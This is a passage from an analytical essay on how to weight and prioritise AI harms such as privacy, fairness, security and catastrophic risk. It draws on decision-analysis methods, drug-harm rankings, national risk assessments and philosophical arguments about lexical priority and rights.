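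One likely reason is that people start from an equal division and don't adjust it enough. Somebody who shares 100 points equally between injury, privacy and pollution gives each about 33. If the list splits privacy into "leaks" and "surveillance", an equal division gives each of the four items 25, so privacy now gets 50 points even though nothing about it has changed.

Splitting also affects judgements of likelihood. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. People judged a cause to be more important when the diagram split it into two branches.

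AI taxonomies contain many such splits. The taxonomy in the Delphi study has seven domains, with two to six risks in each. Environmental harm shares its domain with five other risks, and loss of privacy with one. The table shows how much attention each would get from an organisation that divided its attention equally.

| How the organisation divides its attention | Loss of privacy | Environmental harm |
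|---|---|---|
| Equally between the 24 risks | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Equally between the seven domains, then equally within each | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Equally between NIST's 12 risks | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Privacy gets three times as much attention as the environment in the second row and equal attention in the other two. An organisation that chose the second method might believe it was treating all harms alike.

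In a vote, splitting a harm into separate items can instead lower its rank. The Delphi study's question about top concerns listed "disinformation and influence" and "loss of consensus reality" separately, and they got 22.1% and 21.6%. As one item, they could have got anywhere from 22.1%, if nearly the same people chose both, to 43.7%, if nobody chose both. Anything above 26.8% would have put the combined item ahead of weapons and cyberattacks.

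In the studies by Jiang and colleagues, financial harm, which included privacy violations, had a median rank of 15.5 out of 66, ahead of mass-scale harms such as terrorism at 23. Yet mass-scale harms made up most of the six worst items in every country. The mass-scale category had 13 items, more than any other, and the milder ones pulled its median down, so the same answers would have placed it higher under a narrower definition.

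An easy precaution is to ask for the ranking twice, dividing the categories differently each time, and to trust only the results that appear in both. The harms with the most subheadings would be a natural place to start.

### Numbers people ignore and trades they refuse

A weight should depend on how much harm is at stake, but in the job-choice experiments described earlier, people often ignored the range. Many people also ignore the amount when they value a single harm. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents per bird in the first case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. These people were probably expressing a general wish to protect birds rather than a price per bird.

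Survey questions about AI risks often don't specify how much harm is involved. Someone who says they are "very concerned" about privacy might be thinking of one embarrassing leak or of a surveillance state.

Other people refuse to trade lives for money. In *The psychology of the unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a boy's life-saving transplant and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants disapproved more if he thought about it for a long time, even when he chose to save the boy. When he had to choose between two dying boys, they thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. They found it offensive even to consider weighing a life against money, but saw choosing between two lives as tragic but acceptable.

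This may help explain why safety frameworks rarely state how much weight they give one harm relative to another. Every company with a limited budget makes such trade-offs implicitly, but the public might punish a company that published how many privacy breaches it considered as bad as one death.

In their 1997 paper "Protected Values", Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used that term for values that people refuse to trade. They found that people with such values also tended to care less about quantity, so they might see destroying a large forest as no worse than destroying a small one. Taken literally, a protected value is a form of lexical priority, and people asked to give it a weight in a survey will refuse or give an absurd number. At least one participant in the study by Jiang and colleagues set a fine of 10^17 dollars, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. The answer may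 have been careless, or it may have meant that no fine was large enough. If so, the researchers lost that meaning when they capped the top 5% of answers, a sensible statistical step that replaced it with an ordinary fine.

Protected values are often less absolute than they sound. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner challenged people's protected values, for example by asking them to think of counterexamples, and many accepted that some trade-offs were justified. People were also more willing to trade when the harm was small or improbable. A drafter therefore shouldn't write a lexical rule into a framework just because survey respondents say that a harm must never happen. Drafters can still use these answers to identify the harms for which people will expect the strongest justification.

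### Whether concern about catastrophe crowds out other harms

Critics of frontier safety frameworks often worry that talk of human extinction distracts people from discrimination and other present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Across three experiments, 10,800 participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

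Participants started out much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. The headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, so they can't rule out a slower effect from years of news coverage.

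The surveys also measured concern, which doesn't require participants to trade one harm off against another. A participant can be very worried about both bioweapons and biased hiring, but a company with 50 safety researchers has to decide how many will work on each. Legislators also have limited time. Discrimination, for example, was removed from the EU code's compulsory list for reasons that had little to do with how worried the public was.

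A survey could get closer to this kind of decision by giving people a budget. It might ask them to divide 50 researchers between preventing a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people and preventing the rejection of 100,000 job applicants because of their names. The survey would state how much each researcher would achieve. Since everyone would see the same amounts and probabilities, differences between their answers would mostly reflect values. The answers would still depend on how the survey described the two harms, so its designers would need to vary the wording and the amounts to see whether the implied exchange rate stayed the same.

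## Explicit multi-criteria methods and what they change

In multi-criteria decision analysis, a group states its weights as numbers and then works out which option those weights favour. A survey that asked people to divide 50 researchers between two dangers would produce relative weights for the dangers, but somebody would still have to apply them to a real choice.

### An invented example, step by step

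A hypothetical company has an AI system that screens job applications for thousands of employers. The company can afford one new safeguard this year. All figures in this example are invented.

The first step is to list the options. A data filter would remove names, addresses and other personal details from the system's training data. A bias audit would test every update on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, so engineers could correct any difference in the results. A misuse monitor, a second AI model, would check all the traffic and block attempts to break into accounts.

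The second step is to choose criteria and a way to measure each one. The company picks privacy, fairness, security and the environment, and estimates what each safeguard would do in a year.

| Safeguard | Leaked records prevented | Unfair rejections prevented | Account break-ins prevented | Extra emissions (tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 50,000 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Bias audit | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
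| Misuse monitor | 10,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |

In the third step, the company converts the amount of harm prevented in each column into scores, with 0 for the worst option and 100 for the best. The filter gets 30 for fairness because it prevents 150 of a possible 500 unfair rejections.

| Safeguard | Privacy | Fairness | Security | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 100 | 30 | 10 | 80 |
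| Bias audit | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Misuse monitor | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The distances between scores matter as well as their order. Rogeberg, Bergsvik and colleagues (2018) apply the method in *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy* and give the example of three policies that score 0, 80 and 100. The step from the first to the second is worth four times the step from the second to the third. The company has therefore made a value judgement by using a straight line, which treats the 500th unfair rejection as just as bad as the first.

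The fourth step is swing weighting. The company's managers imagine a safeguard with the worst result in every column, one that prevents nothing and adds 500 tonnes of emissions. They ask which column they would most like to move from worst to best. Suppose they choose security. They give 100 points to preventing 1,000 break-ins and score the other swings against it. They think preventing 50,000 leaks is half as valuable, so they give it 50 points. They give 40 points to preventing 500 unfair rejections and 10 to avoiding 500 tonnes of emissions. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50 for security, 0.25 for privacy, 0.20 for fairness and 0.05 for the environment.

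Because the question states the amounts, anyone can convert the weights into exchange rates. Under these weights, one break-in is as bad as 100 leaked records. A manager who finds that absurd can object, and the group can revise its points.

The fifth step is to multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. The filter gets 0.25 × 100 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.50 × 10 + 0.05 × 80, which is 40. The monitor gets 55 and the audit 25, so the managers should buy the monitor.

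Now suppose that a group representing job applicants accepts every estimate but swaps the points for security and fairness.

| Safeguard | Managers' weights | Applicants' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitor | 55 | 25 |
| Data filter | 40 | 46 |
| Bias audit | 25 | 55 |

The ranking reverses completely, although the two groups agree about all the facts.

The last step, sensitivity analysis, finds out where the ranking changes. Both groups give privacy 0.25 and the environment 0.05, so security and fairness share the remaining 0.70. If s is the weight of security, the totals are:

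Monitor = 5 + 100s

Filter = 50 − 20s

Audit = 75 − 100s

The filter comes first when s is between 0.3125 and 0.375, although neither group ranked it first. It ties with the audit at 0.3125 and with the monitor at 0.375.

The same result is easier to discuss as an exchange rate between unfair rejections and break-ins. With the other two weights fixed, the monitor is best if an unfair rejection is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a break-in, and the audit is best if it is more than about 2.5 times as bad. The ratio is 0.8 under the managers' weights and 5 under the applicants'. The two groups can look for evidence that bears on the ratio, such as how long rejected applicants stay out of work and how much money people lose when someone breaks into their accounts. If both groups settled on a ratio near 2, they would agree on the filter.

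### Pairwise comparison, outranking and rank reversal

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare criteria two at a time and say which is more important and by how much, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. A formula then finds the weights that best fit all the answers. The method also checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, someone who calls security twice as important as privacy, and privacy three times as important as the environment, should call security six times as important as the environment. However, the usual question names the criteria without stating how much of each is at stake, so the answers have the same flaw as any weight without a range.

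Outranking methods, which Bernard Roy pioneered in France in the 1960s, compare options in pairs instead of calculating a total for each. One option outranks another if it does better on criteria that carry enough of the weight and isn't intolerably worse on any other criterion. Suppose the company uses the managers' weights and sets the threshold at 60%. The monitor and the filter both outrank the audit, because each does better on privacy and security, which together carry 75% of the weight. The monitor and the filter each do better than the other on criteria that carry half the weight, so neither outranks the other. These methods suit people who think a good result on one harm can't make up for a terrible result on another, but the methods may not identify a single best option.

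Rank reversal occurs when adding or removing a third option changes the order of two others, although nothing about those two has changed. Suppose the company learns of a fourth safeguard, new servers that would prevent 5,000 break-ins, do nothing for privacy or fairness, and add 500 tonnes of emissions. The top of the security scale is now 5,000, so the monitor's security score falls from 100 to 20 and the filter's from 10 to 2. With the managers' old weights, the monitor's total is 15 and the filter's is 36, so the filter now ranks above the monitor.

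The managers mistakenly kept the old weights. The security swing is now five times as large, so it should get 500 points instead of 100. With these new weights, the monitor scores 18 and the filter 13, which restores the original order.

The problem is harder to avoid in the original analytic hierarchy process, where the options' scores on each criterion add up to one, so adding an option lowers all the others' scores. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of one option could change which existing option ranked first.

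### Twenty drugs and British law

Illegal drugs are the best-known case where explicit weights contradicted an official ranking. British law puts controlled drugs in three classes, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. In October 2009, the home secretary dismissed the psychiatrist David Nutt as chair of the government's drug advisory council after he publicly criticised government drug policy. Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, a review of this work, reports that he repeated an earlier harm rating there, this time weighting the different kinds of harm.

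In *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), committee members and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria in a one-day workshop. Nine of the criteria were harms to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven were harms to others, such as crime and family breakdown. The most harmful drug on each criterion scored 100. The panel then weighted the criteria by comparing how much harm a score of 100 represented on each, which is a form of swing weighting. Harms to users received 46% of the total weight and harms to others 54%.

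| Drug | Overall harm score | Legal status in the UK in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | Legal |
| Heroin | 55 | Class A |
| Crack cocaine | 54 | Class A |
| Powder cocaine | 27 | Class A |
| Tobacco | 26 | Legal |
| Cannabis | 20 | Class B |
| GHB | 19 | Class C |
| Ecstasy | 9 | Class A |
| LSD | 7 | Class A |
| Magic mushrooms | 6 | Class A |

Alcohol came first mainly because of its harm to others, which contributed 46 of its 72 points. Somebody who thinks the law should mainly protect users from themselves might therefore reject the result, but moderate disagreement about the weight on harm to users does not change which drug comes first. Before weighting, the published scores for alcohol are about 57 for harm to users and 85 for harm to others, while those for crack are about 80 and 31. Harm to users would need about 70% of the weight, instead of 46%, for crack to overtake alcohol.

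Other panels have produced rankings that differ from the law. Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026) describes a study in which 17 experts, including three with lived experience of drug use, rated the harms of drugs in the United States. Only one of the five drugs rated most harmful, heroin, was in Schedule I, the most restrictive legal category, compared with four of the five rated least harmful. In *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments*, drug users and addiction doctors both rated alcohol as more harmful than cannabis, although the comparison suggested that each group had its own bias.

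The two panels agree only partly. The American panel rated every drug except cannabis as more harmful to users than to others, whereas the British panel judged that most of alcohol's harm falls on other people. The mismatch between the American ranking and the legal schedules is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks, because lawmakers did not design Schedule I to measure overall harm. It is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

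### Why a harm ranking doesn't settle policy

In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argue that even a perfect ranking would not tell a government which drugs to ban. The government would also need to know how much harm each ban would prevent and how much it would cause. Even if alcohol is the most harmful drug in Britain, banning it could make things worse, because tens of millions of people already drink and criminals would supply many of them.

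Some of the scored harms also depend on the law. Crime, for example, may come from the illegal market rather than the drug itself. And a government cannot set each drug's status separately. Under Nutt and colleagues' scores, a ban on every drug above 40 would cover crack but allow powder cocaine, which is easy to turn into crack.

Caulkins and colleagues also found a fault in the scores themselves. The panel mostly measured harm to users per user, but harm to others across the whole country. Tobacco and GHB both score 37 for harm to users before weighting, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. If the panel had counted total harm to users, tobacco's figure would have been about 170 times GHB's, but its overall score is only about a third higher. This is a serious objection to using the scores for national policy, and changing the weights would not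 remove it.

Another criticism is that adding a score for dependence to a score for damage misses how the two interact. A substance that causes dependence but no other harm is of little concern, and so is a poison that nobody wants to take. A drug that causes both dependence and damage can be disastrous, because people keep taking it despite the damage.

Caulkins and colleagues instead propose a "harm matrix", with a row for each drug under each possible policy and a column for each kind of harm. They want policymakers to see the whole table and make up their own minds. This is close to the company's table of leaks, rejections and break-ins, so the disagreement is mostly about the later steps, in which a panel turns the table into one number. A table without weights avoids imposing scientists' values on voters, but a minister who reads it and then bans a drug has still weighed the harms in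 a way nobody else can see.

Nutt and Lawrence Phillips, who co-wrote the British ranking, later worked with Rogeberg and colleagues on a study that meets the main objection. They scored policies instead of drugs. Participants compared absolute prohibition, decriminalisation, state control and a free market on 27 criteria, separately for alcohol and cannabis. The criteria included benefits, such as well-being and government revenue, as well as harms.

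State control ranked first for both drugs, and absolute prohibition ranked last. For alcohol, the gap between them was 35 points out of 100, and four criteria accounted for three-quarters of it: avoiding the criminalisation of users, raising revenue, preventing a criminal industry and improving community cohesion. Medical harm to users counted in favour of prohibition, because participants expected a ban to reduce drinking. This breakdown lets a reader who disagrees with the result see which judgement to dispute.

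The ranking was robust to changes in the weights of the 27 criteria, but that test doesn't show how different criteria would have affected it. One criterion was whether a policy avoids making users criminals, which absolute prohibition fails almost by definition. Another was whether a policy respects an individual's right to use the drug. The participants included people from Release and the Transform Drug Policy Foundation, two British organisations that campaign for drug law reform. A panel of police officers might have left out the right to use drugs and added respect for the law.

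### Floods, pandemics and cyberattacks

Some governments use similar methods to compare national emergencies. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Wijnmalen and Pruyt, 2009) reports that the Dutch government approved a security strategy in 2007 that classifies threats through multi-criteria analysis. The *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, 2023) still assesses each threat by its consequences and likelihood.

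*Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt and colleagues, 2012) is the government's practical guide to the method. Experts write a scenario for each threat, score its impact on ten criteria grouped under five "vital interests", and assess its probability. The guide includes a sensitivity step before the results go onto a risk diagram.

The interests have different numbers of criteria, so equal treatment of criteria is not equal treatment of interests.

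| Vital interest | Criteria | Share if criteria count equally | Share if interests count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial safety | Loss of territory; damage to international position | 20% | 20% |
| Physical safety | Deaths; serious injury and chronic illness; lack of basic necessities | 30% | 20% |
| Economic safety | Costs | 10% | 20% |
| Ecological safety | Long-term damage to nature | 10% | 20% |
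| Social and political stability | Disruption of daily life; damage to democracy; social unrest | 30% | 20% |

In a comparison between a chemical spill in a nature reserve and a riot, the second rule gives the spill's ecological damage twice as much weight as the first does, though both rules sound neutral.

Some choices come before any weighting. A steering group of senior officials decides which themes the analysts will study, so an emergency it leaves out gets no score. For each theme, the analysts and the relevant ministries then decide whether to describe a severe but unlikely version, a milder but likelier one, or something in between. They might model a flood that covers one town or a whole province. If they model the flood at its worst and a cyberattack at its most likely, the flood will have the higher impact score whatever the weights are.

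The UK's National Risk Register, the public version of the government's own assessment, makes that choice the same way for every risk. It describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and rates its impact on a five-step scale. In the 2023 edition, the second step, "limited", starts at nine deaths or tens of millions of pounds, and the top step, "catastrophic", starts at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions. Dividing the lowest cost in each step by the lowest number of deaths gives about £1.1 million per death for "limited" and £10 million for "catastrophic". The implied price of a death therefore rises with the size of the disaster, whereas it mostly falls on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used for AI risks. As with the American legal thresholds, the pattern may just reflect a preference for round numbers.

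In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, Vlek (2013) criticised the Dutch method for its rigid evaluation of impacts, its lack of stakeholder involvement and its forced comparison of very different scenarios. Vlek also found it unclear how the method decides which risks are acceptable, and added that such weaknesses are not unique to the Netherlands.

The most important of these criticisms is that an assessment led by experts may pre-empt political decisions. The Dutch cabinet formally decides which capabilities to strengthen, but ministers who see a diagram with a flood above a cyberattack may take the order as a fact about the world, when it partly reflects the weights and the choice of scenarios. Showing them the diagram under several sets of weights would at least let them see which parts of the order depend on values.

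### AI methods that start from ranks

Several recent methods try to prioritize AI harms without asking anyone for numerical weights. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue that people can often agree that one harm is worse than another but not by how much. They therefore use only an order of severity, which they combine with records of real incidents. Their data are 816 expert annotations from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents, and record the kind of harm and who suffered it.

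The severity order ranks groups of victims, not injuries. The nine groups, from least to most severe, are artists, "subjects", businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. The method scores each category of harm between 0 and 1, with higher scores for categories whose victims tend to come from the groups ranked as more severe.

The results of this method depend mostly on the order. An incident that kills a user counts as rank 6, while one that mildly misleads the general public counts as rank 9. Vei and colleagues describe their order as illustrative and tell readers to choose their own, but they also conclude that political and physical harms "warrant urgent mitigation".

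The method also turns out to use equal numerical steps between ranks. With nine groups, its formula simplifies to:

Score = (average rank of the victims − 0.5) ÷ 9

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, which corresponds to an average victim rank of about 8.2, between government and the general public. Financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51, with an average rank of about 5.1. Averaging ranks treats the step from artists to subjects as equal to the step from government to the general public, so the method assigns numerical weights without requiring anyone to justify them.

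Vei and colleagues tested whether the results depend on the order of the groups by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times. The ranking of harms hardly changed, but reversing an order of nine groups takes 36 such swaps, so the test covered only small disagreements. Reversing the order changes each score to one minus its original value. Political harm would then fall to 0.15, the lowest score, and financial harm would come first with 0.49. Their own calculation of extremes also shows that the scores depend on the order, with political harm scoring anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 under different orders.

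Few people would want a complete reversal, which would put the general public last. But someone could reasonably put vulnerable groups first and government near the bottom because they think a ministry can look after itself better than a disabled claimant can. That is a much larger change than five random swaps of adjacent entries would usually produce.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, uses severity ratings for the harms themselves. It analyses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, separately for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that a reader can infer from the report. A Lorenz zonoid is a geometric shape that extends the Lorenz curve, a standard way of showing income inequality, to several dimensions, so it can handle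 all three ratings at once.

The two methods give opposite answers for two of the ten harms.

| Kind of harm | Score for direct severity | Place out of ten | Multidimensional concentration | Place out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1st | 0.359 | 10th |
| Environmental damage | 0.250 | 10th | 0.461 | 1st |

This is because the second index measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the severity levels, without accounting for which levels are worse. If every incident had the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm, the index would be 0.462, whether that rating was the mildest or the worst. Environmental damage comes within 0.001 of that figure, and its direct severity score of 0.250 shows that practically every incident was rated 1 on the tracker's scale of 0 to 5. Environmental damage comes first because the tracker records hardly any of it.

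Giudici and colleagues warn that high values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity" or greater importance to society, but they suggest that the harms with the highest values may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. Environmental damage may well deserve attention, since incident reports are a poor record of emissions, but this index is not evidence that it does.

The SCSP framework leaves the weights to its users and includes a note on weighting for each category, but the notes are mostly about whether a harm could arise at all. For instance, the weight for privacy loss depends on whether the system stores or manages personal data. This helps users leave out harms that don't apply, but it doesn't help them decide how much a privacy loss matters compared with an injury.

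SCSP's scores also partly measure precautions. A system gets 5 for physical injury if it poses clear risks, for example because it has minimal safeguards, and 1 if its safeguards are adequate. A badly guarded lawnmower and a badly guarded chemical plant could both get 5. The framework doesn't state a worst case for each category, so users can't turn their weights into exchange rates. It scores benefits from 1 to 5 too, so users have to decide whether a 5 for better medical diagnosis offsets a 5 for privacy loss.

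### What a group gains by stating its weights

Critics can challenge a published weight precisely. Anyone who thinks Nutt's panel gave too much weight to harm to others can calculate how far that weight would have to fall before alcohol no longer ranked first. Critics of the EU code could not do this because its drafters published no weights.

Stating weights also lets people find and fix contradictions before they act. Rogeberg and colleagues had participants compare the same swings (changes from worst to best on a criterion) in different ways. If two criteria had received equal weights, participants might be asked whether the two swings really seemed equally valuable. The EPA's pesticide decisions implied very different values for cancer in farm workers and in consumers, and its officials could have used a similar check before deciding.

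Sensitivity analysis can show that some disagreements don't affect the result. In the example of the three safeguards, the managers gave the environment a weight of 0.05. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the monitor stays ahead of the filter until the environment's weight reaches 0.20. Managers who disagree about the value of a tonne of carbon therefore don't need to settle the question if they all put the environment's weight below 0.20.

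Explicit multi-criteria methods do not give the people who set the weights the right to set them. Caulkins and colleagues point out that a scientist's values may differ from the electorate's, however good the scientist's data are. One partial remedy is to have experts estimate the effects and a representative group of citizens set the weights. Swing weighting makes this division possible because the citizens need to know only the worst and best result on each criterion. An organiser can hide which option produces which result, so that nobody can choose weights to make a favourite win. But the organiser still chooses the criteria, and the group may not include the people who bear the harms.

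Explicit weights also don't improve the estimates they multiply. If the bias audit would prevent 200 unfair rejections a year instead of 500, its total would fall from 55 to 25 at the exchange rates of the group representing applicants, and the filter would rank first with 46. That error matters as much as a large disagreement about values. For many AI harms, nobody yet has an estimate as good as "between 200 and 500".

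## Whether ranking some harms lower can be justified

A regulator with perfect estimates would still have to explain its ranking to the people who suffer the harms it ranks lower. Someone whose medical records leaked may ask why the developer spent most of its safety budget preventing a chemical attack that never happened. The most common answer is that mass death is irreversible and far worse than a leak.

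### Mass death and irreversible loss

Expected deaths support ranking most privacy breaches below mass-casualty attacks. A 0.1% chance of an attack that kills a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, and few privacy breaches are that bad under any plausible weighting of privacy against lives. The collapse of civilisation would also leave nobody able to correct the mistake, whereas after a leak victims can claim compensation and lawmakers can tighten the rules, even though nobody can make the records secret again.

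The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends a demanding version of this view. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom proposed that, as a rule of thumb, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. He called this rule "maxipok".

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives a counterexample to maxipok. Suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists will wipe out humanity with bioweapons this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but also be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make civilisation 5% worse for ever. If a future with neither problem is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95, but following maxipok would mean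 accepting it.

Bostrom's rule would work well if nearly all possible futures were either very good or almost worthless, because the only thing worth changing would be the chance of a good one. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues in reply that a dictator who could never lose power might create almost any kind of society, from terrible to excellent. This is a strong reply, and it also applies to privacy, because mass surveillance that kept such a dictator in power would be as irreversible as many disasters that kill people.

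### When any chance of disaster comes first

A more general problem with strict priority is that a tiny chance of the top harm can outrank the certainty of a lower one, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three ways to handle this and finds fault with each.

He imagines a donor who thinks that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. If any chance of a masterpiece takes priority, all the donor's money goes to art, because almost anyone might produce a masterpiece with enough training. If only a guaranteed masterpiece takes priority, the rule never applies. The donor could instead set a minimum probability. But suppose two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance just below the minimum. Neither gift is justified on its own, but giving both is, because the chance that at least one artist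 succeeds is above the minimum.

The same thing happens with AI models, in reverse. Suppose a regulator allows any release that has less than a 1% chance of causing mass death, and ten companies each release a model with a 0.9% chance. Every model passes, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes mass death is about 8.6%. The EU code is open to this problem because each signatory judges the risks of its own models.

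Some philosophers think strict priority can survive these objections. Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, argues that it can give satisfactory guidance with better tools from decision theory. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, develops this idea by giving each outcome two scores, one for deaths and one for headaches, and comparing headaches only when the death scores are equal. He also lets people ignore risks below a very low threshold, so someone may drive to a pharmacy for a friend's painkillers despite the tiny chance of a fatal accident.

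Smith points out that this creates a new difficulty. Imagine a pile of 10 million pills, ten of them poisoned, and a rule to ignore probabilities below one in five million. If "handing over a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and all ten are ignored. A developer could make the same mistake with biological attacks. If it ignored risks below one in 10,000 and divided the danger into 50 routes, each with a probability of one in 20,000, it would overlook a total risk of about one in 400.

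Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome is rather than how improbable. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some is unlucky but not abnormal, so the risk counts however one divides up the outcomes. This definition is harder to apply to a new AI model, because nobody has enough experience with the model to know what is normal.

The priority could also be narrower. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* notes that putting extreme suffering ahead of mild suffering doesn't require putting it ahead of rights violations or premature death. Similarly, a framework could put mass death ahead of spam without also putting it ahead of mass surveillance.

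The simplest solution is to give mass death a very large weight but not an infinite one. Suppose that one death is as bad as 400,000 leaked records. A company's tenth researcher on biological weapons might prevent 20 expected deaths, and its fiftieth only 0.1. If the fiftieth could instead prevent 100,000 leaks, which are as bad as a quarter of a death, the company should move that person to privacy work. Companies seem to limit the resources they put into preventing the top harms. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). That is a large overhead, but it leaves most of the computing power for other things.

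### Leaving harms to other laws

A harm that ranks low in one framework may get close attention elsewhere. This was part of the drafters' reason for making the assessment of discrimination optional in the EU code. The argument has merit, because a data protection authority has investigators and legal powers that an AI developer lacks, and assessing the same harm twice may waste money.

Some harms also depend heavily on where people use a model. In its December 2024 comments on the code's first draft, Hugging Face argued that persuasion depends too much on context to evaluate meaningfully at the model level. OpenAI also relies partly on outside institutions to address this risk. When it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it cited its support for Florida and California laws on tracing the origin of AI-made content, and its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which works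 on standards for such tracing.

However, the argument works only if the other laws cover the harm and are enforced. Equality law often depends on complaints, and job applicants seldom learn that a model marked them down. If a biased model unfairly rejects 10,000 people, 1% of them suspect it, and a tenth of those go to court, judges will see ten cases. The developer could have found the whole pattern by testing the model on pairs of CVs.

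Gaps can also appear between laws that each work as intended. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "the risk fragmentation problem". Separate frameworks, each with its own terms and methods, cover social, catastrophic and existential risks, and dangers can build up unnoticed between them. For example, a privacy regulator may check how a chatbot stores voters' data and an election regulator may check political advertisements, but neither checks whether the chatbot uses the data to change people's votes.

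A defender can fairly reply that gaps are a reason to coordinate frameworks, not to put every harm into one. But the defender then has to show that the omitted harms are covered elsewhere. A framework could name the law and the authority responsible for each harm it leaves out, and start covering any harm that the authority lacks the power or staff to deal with.

### Rights that no total can outweigh

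Philosophers in another tradition reject ranking by total harm. On this view, a company owes each person privacy and equal treatment, so it wrongs a customer by spying on them even if millions of others benefit slightly. Smith cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that nobody may infringe a person's rights to benefit society in general. A threshold of thousands of deaths excludes such wrongs, however clear they are.

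Absolute rights are hard to apply when facts are uncertain. Huemer discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that required certainty would never convict anyone, but with any lower standard it would sometimes convict an innocent person. An AI developer has a similar problem if it reports users to the police when it is 99% sure that they are planning an attack. After 1,000 reports, it will have exposed the conversations of about ten innocent people. If it reports nobody, it may fail to protect people who have a right not to be killed.

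One response is to distinguish harm people intend from harm they merely foresee. This explains why many people think a pilot may bomb a military target near civilians but may not target the civilians. A framework could likewise forbid developers to sell a model for stalking, whatever the benefits, while treating accidental leaks as a risk to reduce. But the distinction doesn't settle the case of the police reports, because the developer intends to expose every user it reports without knowing which ones are innocent. Huemer makes a similar objection about harming someone who may be innocent.

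A right against every risk would also forbid too much. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which carries a tiny risk of a fire that kills somebody else. Nobody has a right to stop other people from making toast. Training a model on public text carries a small risk for almost everyone named in the text, so an absolute right against that risk would rule out most models.

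Rights are more useful as minimum standards. A company might owe everyone a test for bias, a way to complain and a correction when it makes a mistake. It could not cut the bias tests just because another project would prevent more total harm. If meeting these standards takes eight of its 50 safety researchers, it can assign the other 42 to whatever work prevents the most harm. People will still disagree about how high the minimum should be, especially when raising it takes staff away from preventing deaths.

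### Who bears a low rank

Ranking harms by their total can also hide how they are spread across people. Suppose five separate systems decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, a flat, insurance and unemployment benefit, and each wrongly rejects 10% of people. If the errors are independent, one person in 100,000 is wrongly refused all five. If one biased model makes all five decisions, it might reject the same 10% every time. The total number of wrongful rejections is the same, but in the second case a tenth of the population is refused all five.

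Hugging Face recommended research on this kind of compounding. It mainly objected that the first draft gave too much attention to remote hazards and too little to more likely ones. Three of the six compulsory risks depended mainly on malicious users. The draft almost entirely left out accidental harm from companies deploying immature AI on a huge scale, such as a global outage caused by faulty AI-written code.

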